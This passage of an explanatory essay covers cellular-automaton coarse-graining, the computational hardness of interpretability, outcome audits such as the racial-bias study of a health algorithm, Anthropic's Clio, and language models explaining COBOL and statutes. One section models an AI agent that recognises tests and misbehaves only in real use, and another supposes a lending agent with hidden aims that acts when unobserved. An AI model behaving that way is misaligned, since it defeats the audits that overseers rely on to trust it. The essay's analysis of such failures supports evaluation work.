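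They used coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that keeps only some large-scale quantities. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and looked for a way to turn each block into a single cell, along with a new rule for the simplified row, so that:

simplify(old rule run for N steps) = new rule run for one step on the simplified start

This is the same test that causal abstraction applies to a model of traffic or a neural network. It has to hold exactly for every starting row. The table gives four of the results.

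| Original rule | Simplified version | What it still predicts | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic | Pairs of cells become "empty", "half full" or "full" | Where the road is clear, flowing or jammed | Which half of a pair holds the car |
| Rule 146 | Rule 128, with blocks of three cells | How long runs of 1s shrink | Everything smaller than a block of three 1s |
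| Rule 110 | A rule with 63 states, with blocks of six cells | Almost everything | One distinction among 64 possible blocks |
| Rule 110 | Rule 0, with blocks of five cells | That the pattern 01010 never appears after the start | Everything else |

The lost information is sometimes important. In Rule 146, changing a small detail of the starting row can have effects that spread without limit, yet the original and changed versions look identical after simplification. Whether that detail matters depends on what the person asking wants to know.

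Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reported finding simpler versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 they could not simplify were Rule 30 (the usual example of irreducibility), Rules 45, 106 and 154, and the variants of these four with left and right or 0 and 1 swapped. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search for simplifications into elementary rules from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven. They found 56 new simplifications, all with blocks of five or six cells, but left open how to prove that there are no others.

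The figure of 240 makes coarse-graining look more useful than it is, because it counts any simplification that isn't completely constant. In the table's last two rows, one version of Rule 110 is nearly as complicated as the original, and the other predicts almost nothing of interest. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule for which they could show that a provably irreducible process had a predictable simplification. They found a better example among larger automata. If its rule is completed in a particular way, one universal automaton with 14 states per cell has a four-state version in which nothing ever changes. This version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the complicated activity around them.

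Israeli and Goldenfeld also suspect that nearly every automaton has a simpler description at a large enough scale. A table that lists what happens to every possible large block is enormous, but a short program can generate it from the original rule, so it must contain a lot of regularity. In tests on thousands of random rules, those with more regular tables were more likely to have a valid simplification. This held even when the researchers excluded some of the most trivial simplifications. They couldn't prove the connection, and a simple description might appear only at a scale that nobody cares about.

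### How hard it is to find a short explanation

A short explanation may also exist but be hard to find. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) treats understanding a network as compression, and measures it by the computation needed to check the network's behaviour on all inputs. An explanation that doesn't reduce this computation hasn't compressed anything. This is a stricter standard than most people would apply to a refused loan, where they want only a short reason for one decision.

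A sufficient reason is a set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision whatever her other details are. Suppose a bank gives 3 points for steady income, 2 for savings, 1 for long tenure and 1 for a listed phone number, and approves anyone with at least 4. For an applicant who has all four, income and savings are a sufficient reason, because they give her 5 points without the other two. No single fact is enough, so no sufficient reason is smaller than this one.

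*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard it is to answer such questions for models with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "easy" means computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
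| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing facts lead to approval? | #P-complete | Easy | #P-complete |

For a linear model like the points system, a program can always find a smallest reason for a decision. It ranks the facts by how strongly they favour the decision, then adds them in that order until the chosen facts guarantee it.

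A decision tree applies a series of tests, each depending on the result of the last. The results on the applicant's path guarantee the decision, but some may be irrelevant. If the tree tests tenure first and then approves anyone with high income on either branch, tenure appears on every path but is never part of the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision. Checking whether a given set is sufficient is easy, but with 30 inputs there are over a billion sets to consider. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every tree.

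With a neural network, a program may also have to check each candidate set by searching through all the ways of filling in the other facts for one that changes the decision. This extra search puts the problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which mathematicians believe would remain hard even with a machine that solved NP-complete problems instantly.

These results partly support Rudin's preference for readable models. A tree is easier than a neural network on all four questions. But between trees and linear models, neither is easier overall, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that ease of computation is the right definition of interpretability.

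Mechanistic interpretability faces similar problems. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied tasks such as finding a small circuit, meaning a set of neurons that by itself reproduces a network's output. Many versions of these tasks are NP-hard or worse, even when the circuit only has to work for one input. Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty, and many of the problems remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

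*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained tiny networks with two inputs to perform simple logical operations, then tried to list every circuit that explained the networks' behavior. There were so many candidates that the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. The number of possible interpretations of each circuit also grew exponentially with the circuit's size.

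### Why a hard problem may still be solvable

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Every known fast method would fail on some trees or networks, but the bank's model may not be one of them. A tree with only three questions, for example, is easy to search completely. Barceló and colleagues call for research into what makes a model hard to interpret in practice.

The search for simpler automata took far less computation than a naive estimate would suggest. With blocks of seven cells, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to turn blocks into single cells. Trying them one by one, at a thousand a second, would take more than 10²⁷ years. Song and Grochow covered them all on an ordinary laptop, because their program discarded a whole family of possibilities as soon as one choice led to a contradiction. Nobody has shown that this problem is as hard in the worst case as the ones about neural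 networks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it does show that a search can be feasible even with a huge number of candidates.

Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that it is sensible to start from the worst case while so little is known about which networks are easy. They also take experiments in which methods find conflicting or unfaithful circuits as a sign that the difficulty is real. That evidence is hard to interpret, since a poor method can also fail on an easy problem, but it is a good reason not to assume that larger computers will remove the difficulty. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets.

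A better response is to settle for a reason that may not be the smallest but has no unnecessary facts. A program can start with all the facts about an applicant and drop them one at a time, keeping only those it needs to guarantee the decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) confirms that finding such a reason is easy for decision trees. But if the facts only have to make the decision probable, rather than guarantee it, even this search becomes NP-hard for trees.

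Adolfi and colleagues propose a similar compromise for circuits. They show that it is feasible to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it, though other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary. An engineer could use that neuron to switch off the circuit's behaviour, but couldn't claim to have found the simplest explanation.

### Is there a design to find?

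Wolfram has a deeper reason to doubt that neural networks have short explanations. *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* studies very simple systems that can learn, and concludes that machine learning and biological evolution are closely alike and both depend on computational irreducibility. His publisher, Wolfram Media, summarises his view of machine learning as "less about hidden design and more about sampling complexity". On this view, training tries out complicated processes and keeps those that happen to do the job. If this is right, there may be no plan behind a network for an engineer to find.

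Wolfram's account of why training works is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of a trained network is unreadable. Training selects for useful behaviour, and a useful process can be simple. For example, Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing brackets only averages a signal, and ordinary models made the mistake it predicts. Researchers should perhaps expect networks to contain readable parts surrounded by computation that has no summary shorter than itself. Wolfram's view is then a reason not to assume that the whole network will eventually be readable.

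### From irreducible automata to an unexplainable society

Complicated parts don't guarantee irreducible behaviour. Thousands of drivers with complicated minds produced an 80-minute journey that anyone can calculate. So although AI agents are more complicated than Rule 30, it doesn't follow from Wolfram's argument that a society of them must be irreducible. Even if it were, this would rule out only shortcuts to exact prediction, and people might still be able to explain it.

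Investigators could still explain a past event, because the computation has already happened and, with good records, they can change one message and rerun what followed. This works even for Rule 30. If someone flips the starting cell 1,024 places to the left, the value of the original cell after 1,024 steps always flips too. But many other cells may also have affected that value, so a true answer to "what would have changed this?" can leave out most of the causes. One such answer may be enough for a baker who was refused credit, but a regulator who wants to prevent the next credit shortage needs more.

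A simulation of an irreducible system can also run faster than the system itself, even though it can't skip any steps. If ten banks' agents spend most of the day waiting for customers, a regulator could simulate a month of their decisions overnight. This wouldn't work for a whole economy that already uses most of the available computers, because an exact simulation would need about as many again.

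Most policy questions are coarse. A regulator needs to know whether lending will fall if one vendor supplies half the banks, not which baker will be refused a loan on a given day. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) interprets the work on automata as showing that a predictive theory may simply depend on finding the right level of description.

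There are good reasons to doubt that societies always have such a level. Averages work for a gas because it has an enormous number of similar molecules, none of which matters much alone. Ecologists have argued that many ecosystems have too few parts, which interact too locally, for averages to be reliable. Averages can also be unreliable for groups of AI agents, because one agent can account for much of what the group does. During the attack on Hugging Face, a single agent sent about a tenth of the assignments.

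Shared models make averages less reliable too. If 1,000 lending agents each have an independent 5% chance of misreading a new tax form, usually between 36 and 64 of them will misread it. If they are all copies of one agent and behave identically, either none will or all 1,000 will. The number of failures is then harder to forecast, but the failures are easier to explain afterwards because they all have the same cause.

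The strongest objection is that agents can respond to the description. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical patterns in an economy may break down when governments base policy on them, because people change their behaviour. If a regulator announces that a certain ratio predicts credit shortages, lenders' agents may learn to keep the ratio low without lending more. Cells in an automaton can't do this, and their rule never changes, whereas firms replace their agents, connect them in new ways and invent products. Israeli and Goldenfeld limit their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules.

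This objection shows that coarse descriptions of a society will need constant checking and will sometimes fail without warning, but not that all of them will fail. Central banks and insurers rely on imperfect descriptions every day, and a rough forecast of a credit shortage is useful even if it holds only until the next generation of agents arrives.

People can also choose some of the rules, which physicists can't do with a gas. American stock exchanges, for example, pause trading when the main share index falls 7% in a day. However complicated the trading programs are, this guarantees a pause before the index can fall further, though it doesn't help anyone predict prices. Banks could likewise restrict their agents to fixed message types or limit how much those agents depend on one another, but this would make the agents less flexible. Rule 110 is undecidable because it can carry out any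 computation, and similarly, the ability to handle any request in free text is much of what makes an agent both useful and hard to predict.

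## Is it enough to explain what AI systems do to people, rather than how they work?

A regulator who can't follow how the banks' AI agents reach their decisions can still count who gets a loan. A consequence-level explanation describes what a system does to the world and how that varies with circumstances, such as "this agent refuses bakeries twice as often when a tax record is missing". A mechanism-level explanation describes how the system produces its behaviour internally. If consequence-level explanations were enough, most people could leave the difficult work of interpreting neural networks to engineers.

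### The case against starting with neurons

The AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argues that researchers should try to understand AI by starting with larger patterns rather than its smallest parts. Meteorologists work this way instead of tracing every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

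One of its main arguments is that an explanation a person can keep in mind would have to be around a billion times smaller than the model it explains. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a summary that short captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary that leaves things out will probably omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

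This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, though people usually want to understand only one decision or one kind of mistake. The point about rare cases also counts against the larger patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, because those patterns leave out exceptions.

They also describe the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons that the large model Chinchilla used for one task, but those neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The essay's assessment was a useful warning in May 2025, but it looks too harsh now that Shone and Dunlap have used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

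Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. In their alternative, representation engineering, researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them, for example to make a model more honest. They point out that an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought through individual neurons, so Amodei's MRI comparison suits their approach better than his. They disagree with him about where inside the model to start, which doesn't settle whether anyone needs to look inside.

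### Studying machines in their surroundings

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, come closer to a consequence-level approach. They propose studying AI systems much as biologists study animals, by observing and experimenting on them in the places where they operate. They borrow four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the science of animal behaviour. For the bank's agent, these would be:

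- **Mechanism:** what triggers a refusal, given the agent's design and the documents it receives?
- **Development:** how did the agent acquire this behaviour, for example through training or a software update?
- **Function:** what does the behaviour do for the firms that keep the agent in use?
- **Evolution:** what did the agent's developers carry over from earlier systems?

Asking what function a behaviour serves can reveal causes that no study of the network would. Suppose an AI agent used by some banks refuses doubtful applications quickly, which saves staff time. Those banks cut their costs, and other banks copy them. The behaviour spreads because of competition, and an engineer could not discover that cause by examining the agent's neurons.

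Mechanism is one of the four questions, and Rahwan and colleagues expect that answering it will require more work on interpretability. But they also give reasons to study behaviour when the mechanism is inaccessible. Companies often keep the mechanism secret, and even someone with the code may be unable to predict what a system will do once it interacts with people and other systems.

### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

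An audit in American healthcare shows how much researchers can learn by studying what a system does to people. Hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose which patients with complicated illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The industry estimates that such tools score around 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used.

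Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large hospital and linked them to medical records. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. When they simulated a selection without this gap in health, the Black share of the patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

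The algorithm didn't use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, as a stand-in for medical need. The audit compared two averages among patients with the same score:

average cost, given the score: roughly equal for Black and White patients

average number of illnesses, given the score: higher for Black patients

The algorithm was fair when judged by cost. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. An accurate prediction of their costs therefore understated their needs.

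To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
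| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, though the group then accounted for less of the total spending. The manufacturer repeated the audit on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. In an experiment, predicting a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, the researchers and the company were still working towards a version for hospitals.

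New York regulators responded within days by telling UnitedHealth Group to stop using the algorithm or show that there was no problem with it, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", saying that health systems use much more than cost to select patients, according to Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The objection has some force because doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but the audit showed that they corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random from those with similar scores.

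American law has since addressed such tools more directly. A federal rule prohibits healthcare organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". This prohibition took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. In October 2025, a court struck down other parts of the rule, which concerned the definition of sex discrimination.

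Nobody needed to examine individual neurons to find or reduce this bias, but the researchers did need to know what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. They write that without an algorithm's training data, objective and method, outsiders can only guess why a disparity arises. This case also suited this kind of audit unusually well, because one design choice explained most of the problem. Nobody trained the bank's agent on a single number that stands for "should get a loan", so a similar audit could find that it treats bakers badly without finding anything as easy to change.

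### Comparing outcomes

An outcome audit compares what happens to different groups of people, and its result depends on what it compares. Suppose a bank labels borrowers in two towns as high or low risk. In both towns, half of the high-risk borrowers default and a tenth of the low-risk borrowers do, so the labels mean the same thing in each town, and an audit of default rates within each label would show no difference. But the bank labels 40 of every 100 borrowers high-risk in the first town and only 10 of every 100 in the second, so an audit of how often borrowers get that label would show a large difference.

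In the first town, 74 of the 100 borrowers repay, and 20 of them have the high-risk label (27%). In the second, 86 repay, and 5 of them have the label (6%). An auditor who compares repayment rates among borrowers with the same label will find no difference between the towns, but one who compares how often reliable borrowers are labelled high-risk will find a large one. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that a score can't pass both checks except in special cases, such as when its predictions are perfect. The dispute over COMPAS, the criminal risk score, was about this conflict. The news organisation ProPublica called the score discriminatory by one standard, and its manufacturer defended it by the other.

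Some outcomes are also missing from the data. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. If it wrongly refuses every baker in a region, its repayment records will contain no evidence of the mistake.

Even complete records may not reveal a cause. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of data on visa applicants' countries, religions and jobs. The same data could arise whether or not officials take religion into account, because religion and country are related. An experiment or outside knowledge is needed to tell which is happening.

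The organisation that makes decisions usually has the best records of them, but not necessarily of their effects. The hospital had both risk scores and blood tests. A bank knows whom it refused, but evidence of what happened to those people next might be in tax records or other banks' files. Outside auditors therefore often need legal powers or the company's cooperation to get these records.

### Experiments with random assignment

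The simplest experiment uses paired applications that differ in one respect. An auditor could send a lender many applications, choose at random which of two names to put on each, and compare the results. Journalists and regulators can do this themselves because they don't need access to the lender's systems. The method measures the effect of the name, but Kusner and Loftus warn that few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name. Such tests can therefore underestimate discrimination.

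The health algorithm is an extreme example. An auditor who changed only a patient's recorded race would have found no effect, because race wasn't an input. The bias came from a lifetime of unequal access to care, which had already affected the patient's bills.

A company can also run randomised trials on real cases. For example, the bank could randomly send half of its applications to the agent and half to loan officers, then compare refusals and defaults. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so the difference in results estimates the effect of using the agent. The bank could also approve a small random sample of applicants the agent would refuse, to learn how many repay. That would cost money, but it would fill the gap in the bank's records.

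Such a trial can miss effects that spread from one group to the other. If the agent's refusals enter shared credit records, they may also influence the loan officers' decisions, and the measured difference between the groups will be misleading. Researchers could instead assign whole regions to different systems, but a trial with ten regions in effect compares only ten cases, however many people live in them. Usually only the firms and public bodies that deploy a system can run these trials, and they may prefer not to know the answer.

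### Summarising millions of conversations

Audits and experiments start with a question. AI companies can also search records of real use for problems that nobody thought to ask about. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. Clio uses AI models to analyse conversations with Claude in five steps:

1. A model extracts facts about each conversation, such as its topic.
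2. A program turns these short descriptions into lists of numbers and groups similar ones.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy, from broad categories down to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the results on a map or in a tree.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is a good result, but real conversations are messier than ones a model generates from a list of categories.

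Clio can find problems that are invisible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern led investigators to a network of automated accounts, which they banned. A regulator looking for a regional credit shortage would need to notice the same kind of pattern across credit refusals that are each defensible on their own.

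Anthropic has also used Clio to audit its own safety filters. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning conversations were, then compared its ratings for each group of conversations with how often the filters flagged that group. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they differed, the filters were flagging harmless questions about Dungeons & Dragons monsters and often missing translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison wouldn't reveal any mistakes that the filters and the Claude model shared.

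The method has other gaps. It can't establish what a user intended or what happened after the conversation ended. Because it looks for patterns across many conversations, it isn't suited to finding a single catastrophic misuse and can't prove that a harmful behaviour is absent. The published results also leave out business customers, including firms that build their own products on Claude. If the bank's agent ran on Claude, its decisions about bakers wouldn't appear in those results.

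Protecting privacy makes some of these gaps hard to close. For ordinary research, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how someone might extract private information from Clio-style summaries, gives the example of removing groups with fewer than 50 conversations. At that threshold, the results would leave out a complaint shared by thirty bakers. An internal audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in Clio's final summaries, but the design offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Without that guarantee, it is harder to let outsiders run their own searches, so the public mostly has to rely on what the company chooses to look for and publish.

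### When a model can recognise a test

The strongest reason to look inside a model is that its past behaviour may not show what it will do in new conditions. If a model passes all of 3,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. But this estimate holds only for situations like the tests, and a model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in each.

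Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of tests, only 30 of the 3,000 reveal how it normally behaves. The chance that it passes all of them is:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

The auditors would probably conclude that the failure rate was below 0.1%, when in real use it was ten times as high. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly, because 99 out of 100 would be wasted.

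Behavioural tests are much more useful if the model rarely recognises them as tests. Anthropic's probe for test awareness in Claude Mythos gave a positive reading at most 17% of the time. If that agent recognised 17% of the tests, about 2,490 would still show its normal behaviour, and it would almost certainly fail some of them. This is reassuring only if the probe detects most cases of awareness and the model isn't especially good at recognising the most important tests. Tests of serious misconduct may be the easiest to recognise, because they often involve unusual temptations. Such a probe provides evidence from inside a model that helps auditors decide how far to trust its behaviour in tests.

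Auditors can also observe the system outside tests. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Monitoring real use can also catch an AI system that behaves well only when tested, as long as the bad behaviour is common enough to notice and has a visible effect. But it can't reveal in advance what a model will do only when a rare opportunity arises.

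### Which question needs which explanation?

Someone who wants compensation mostly needs to show what the system did to her. Suppose banks refused 20% of the region's bakers before they adopted the agent and 50% afterwards, with no other change. The banks now refuse 50 of every 100 bakers and would have refused at most 20 of those 50 without the agent, so the agent caused at least 30 of the refusals. That may be enough to justify a compensation fund, but it doesn't identify the 30 bakers. To find out whether a particular woman was among them, an investigator would have to correct the supplier's reply in her file and run the application again, but wouldn't need to examine the agent's neurons.

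Fixing a system requires knowing which part to change. For the health algorithm, that part was the choice to predict costs, and for the bakery it might be the supplier's ambiguous message. An outcome audit can show that a fix is needed and, later, whether it worked, but it may give engineers little idea where to start. If the fault is a tendency that a language model learned in training, they may need interpretability tools to find it, or they may replace the model instead.

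An explanation of what produced past outcomes is more useful than a table of them for predicting what will happen when conditions change. Someone who knows that a health score follows spending can predict that it will rise if patients who used to go without care begin to receive it, even if their health stays the same. Gao and colleagues used their account of how a network counts brackets to predict its mistakes on long lists before anyone had tested them. But explaining a model's internals isn't enough. Even a perfect account of how the health algorithm predicted costs couldn't have shown that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs, because that was a fact about American healthcare.

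Hidden aims are the hardest case for explanations that cover only what AI systems do to people. Two lending agents could make identical decisions for years, even if one would favour its vendor's business partners once it judged that nobody was checking. Even after an incident, the consequences may fit several motives. From its effects alone, the attack on Hugging Face could have been attempted theft or sabotage, and only the agents' written reasoning suggested another motive. Interpretability tools might reveal a hidden aim earlier, but they can't yet show that a model has none. A bank that can't rule out hidden aims can still limit the harm they could do, for example by requiring a loan officer to approve any large loan.

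## Can language models explain old code and regulations?

Banks and governments relied on systems they barely understood long before they used AI. The bank's agent, for example, may record its refusals in an account system that programmers wrote in the 1970s and have patched ever since. Language models can read such programs, and the laws behind them, far faster than people. Old code should be easier to explain than a neural network, because a person wrote every instruction in it, usually for a reason.

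### How people lost track

Many of these systems use COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. Banks, insurers, hospitals and governments still run billions of lines of it. According to *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026), the vast majority of old COBOL programs lack adequate comments or design documents, and the people who wrote them have often retired. Replacing such a system is expensive. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) cites a five-year project that cost the Commonwealth Bank of Australia $749.9 million.

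The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, mostly to operate and maintain existing systems, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). In 2019 the office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed the ten old systems that most needed replacing or updating. Agencies had finished work on three of them by February 2025.

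Laws accumulate in a similar way, as legislators add exceptions and cross-references to rules that their predecessors wrote. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes the result in American unemployment insurance, which differs from state to state. In one office, colleagues called a man who had processed claims for 17 years "the new guy." Lawyers at the Department of Labor need more than six months to compile a 200-page yearly comparison of the states' laws.

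### From old code to tested rules

Engineers who use language models to explain or replace an old program usually need some version of these five steps:

1. **Map the dependencies.** A conventional program lists which files call one another and which data each one reads or changes.
2. **Summarise the parts.** A language model describes each section in plain language, then combines the descriptions into summaries of whole files. It needs the map, because the meaning of a variable may depend on a file it hasn't seen.
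3. **Extract the business rules.** The model states each rule as a condition and a result, and links it to the lines it came from. *CoSTAR* (2026), a method for summarising COBOL, tells the model not to infer a business meaning unless the code states one.
4. **Write tests that pin down present behaviour.** Engineers run the old program on many inputs and record what it does, mistakes included.
5. **Compare the versions.** They run the new program on the same inputs and investigate every difference.

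The last two steps matter because a summary can be fluent and wrong. Suppose an invented bank's fee program contains these lines:

```
IF ACCT-STATUS = "S" GO TO PRINT-STATEMENT.
   (400 lines of other steps)
IF BALANCE < 500 ADD 12 TO FEE-DUE.
```

A model summarises the last section as "Accounts holding less than $500 pay a $12 monthly fee." A programmer builds the new version from that sentence. But "S" stands for suspended, and the first line sends suspended accounts straight to statement printing, so they never pay the fee.

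| Account | Fee in the old program | Fee in the new program |
|---|---|---|
| Active, $800 | $0 | $0 |
| Active, $300 | $12 | $12 |
| Suspended, $300 | $0 | $12 |

The comparison reveals the mistake only if the test data include a suspended account with a low balance. If one account in 1,000 fits that description, a random sample of 100 will probably contain none. The engineers would do better to replay a full month of real accounts or write a test for every branch in the code.

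The test also doesn't show why the exemption exists. A court might have ordered it, or a programmer might have put the jump in the wrong place in 1983. Someone at the bank still has to find out before deciding whether to keep it.

### How well does this work on COBOL?

*AgentModernize* (2026) tested a more elaborate version of this process on eight invented modernisation tasks. AI agents first extracted a specification from the old code, then wrote new code from it. In one task, they found an exemption for suspended accounts that was only implicit in the order of the COBOL instructions, but the new program still scored just 50% for behaving like the original.

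Most of the other scores were lower. With a small model, the agents averaged 23.0%, compared with 12.4% when the same model did the whole job from a single prompt. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised coding model from early 2026, the agents scored lower than the single prompt, at 7.8% compared with 16.0%. Every method scored zero on one task because the new code contained the individual checks but didn't connect them in the right sequence. Letting the agents see their failures and try again sometimes helped a lot, and raised one score from zero to 53.3%.

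Eight tasks are too few to rank the methods. With GPT-5.3-Codex, most of the single prompt's average comes from a perfect score on one task. Newer models may do much better. But the results are a good reason to distrust a convincing specification until someone has run the code generated from it.

Real systems are probably harder than such tests. When *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) had AI agents generate COBOL and then deliberately make it messier, experts with decades of experience still found the programs too clean. For example, the programs had no COPY statements, which pull in text from other files and appear throughout real COBOL. Summaries of real programs are also hard to score, because researchers normally compare them with human-written summaries, which most old programs don't have.

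### Half a million lines in 11 days

A much larger translation succeeded in May 2026, on a program whose authors were still around. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines without comments, and the work took 11 days. It would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so he has an interest in the project looking good. But the blogger Willison (2026) found the new version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

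Sumner first spent three hours with Claude on a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning. At peak, about 64 copies were working at once.

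The main test of the translation was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The suite is written in a third language, so it could run unchanged on both versions. Sumner merged the new code once it passed every test on every platform. Users have since found 19 faults that the translation introduced, all now fixed.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Bun had plenty of bugs when it was passing the same tests in Zig. Kelley wrote this after a bitter falling-out with Sumner, but the point doesn't depend on who makes it. The tests were used for an easier task this time, showing only that the new program behaved like the old one, but they still missed bugs. A placeholder number in the translated code cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects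 exceeded the new limit.

Sumner also says that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code, because the translation follows the original closely. He read much of it side by side with the original. His claim is plausible for his team, although nobody has tested it. But most of the 19 faults came from lines that looked the same in both languages and did different things. In one case, an instruction inside a check ran in every version of the Zig program. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, which removed the instruction too, so a feature that worked for Bun's developers broke for their users. A programmer who read the Rust line as if it were Zig would have wrongly expected the instruction to run for users.

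The translation seems to have preserved an understanding that the team already had. A faithful translation of a COBOL program with no surviving authors would produce a modern program that nobody understood. That would still be an improvement, because more programmers could read it and better tools exist for examining it. But they would have to explain the program separately, and passing every test wouldn't show that they had.

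### Searching fifty states' laws

Researchers at Stanford built STARA, a tool that finds every provision in a body of law that bears on a question. It splits a legal code into sections, records how they nest, and attaches the definitions and cross-references that each section relies on. A keyword filter discards most of the text to save money. A language model then picks out the relevant provisions from what is left and cites them.

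Afane and colleagues, some of whom helped build STARA, tested it on LaborBench, a question set from *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025). They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, with the Department of Labor's comparison as the answer key. The table also includes two commercial products and the best ordinary system from an earlier study. That system searched for relevant passages and had a language model answer from them.

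| System | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best ordinary search-and-answer system | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, with a corrected answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The table includes the last row because the government's lawyers had also made mistakes. STARA gave a positive answer in 181 cases where the key had a negative one, and in 135 of those cases the researchers found a real provision that the lawyers had left out. Many of these provisions concerned people who had been overpaid and might not have to repay the money, for example because the agency had caused the error. In the 135 cases, AI supplied knowledge that the responsible department had lost or perhaps never had.

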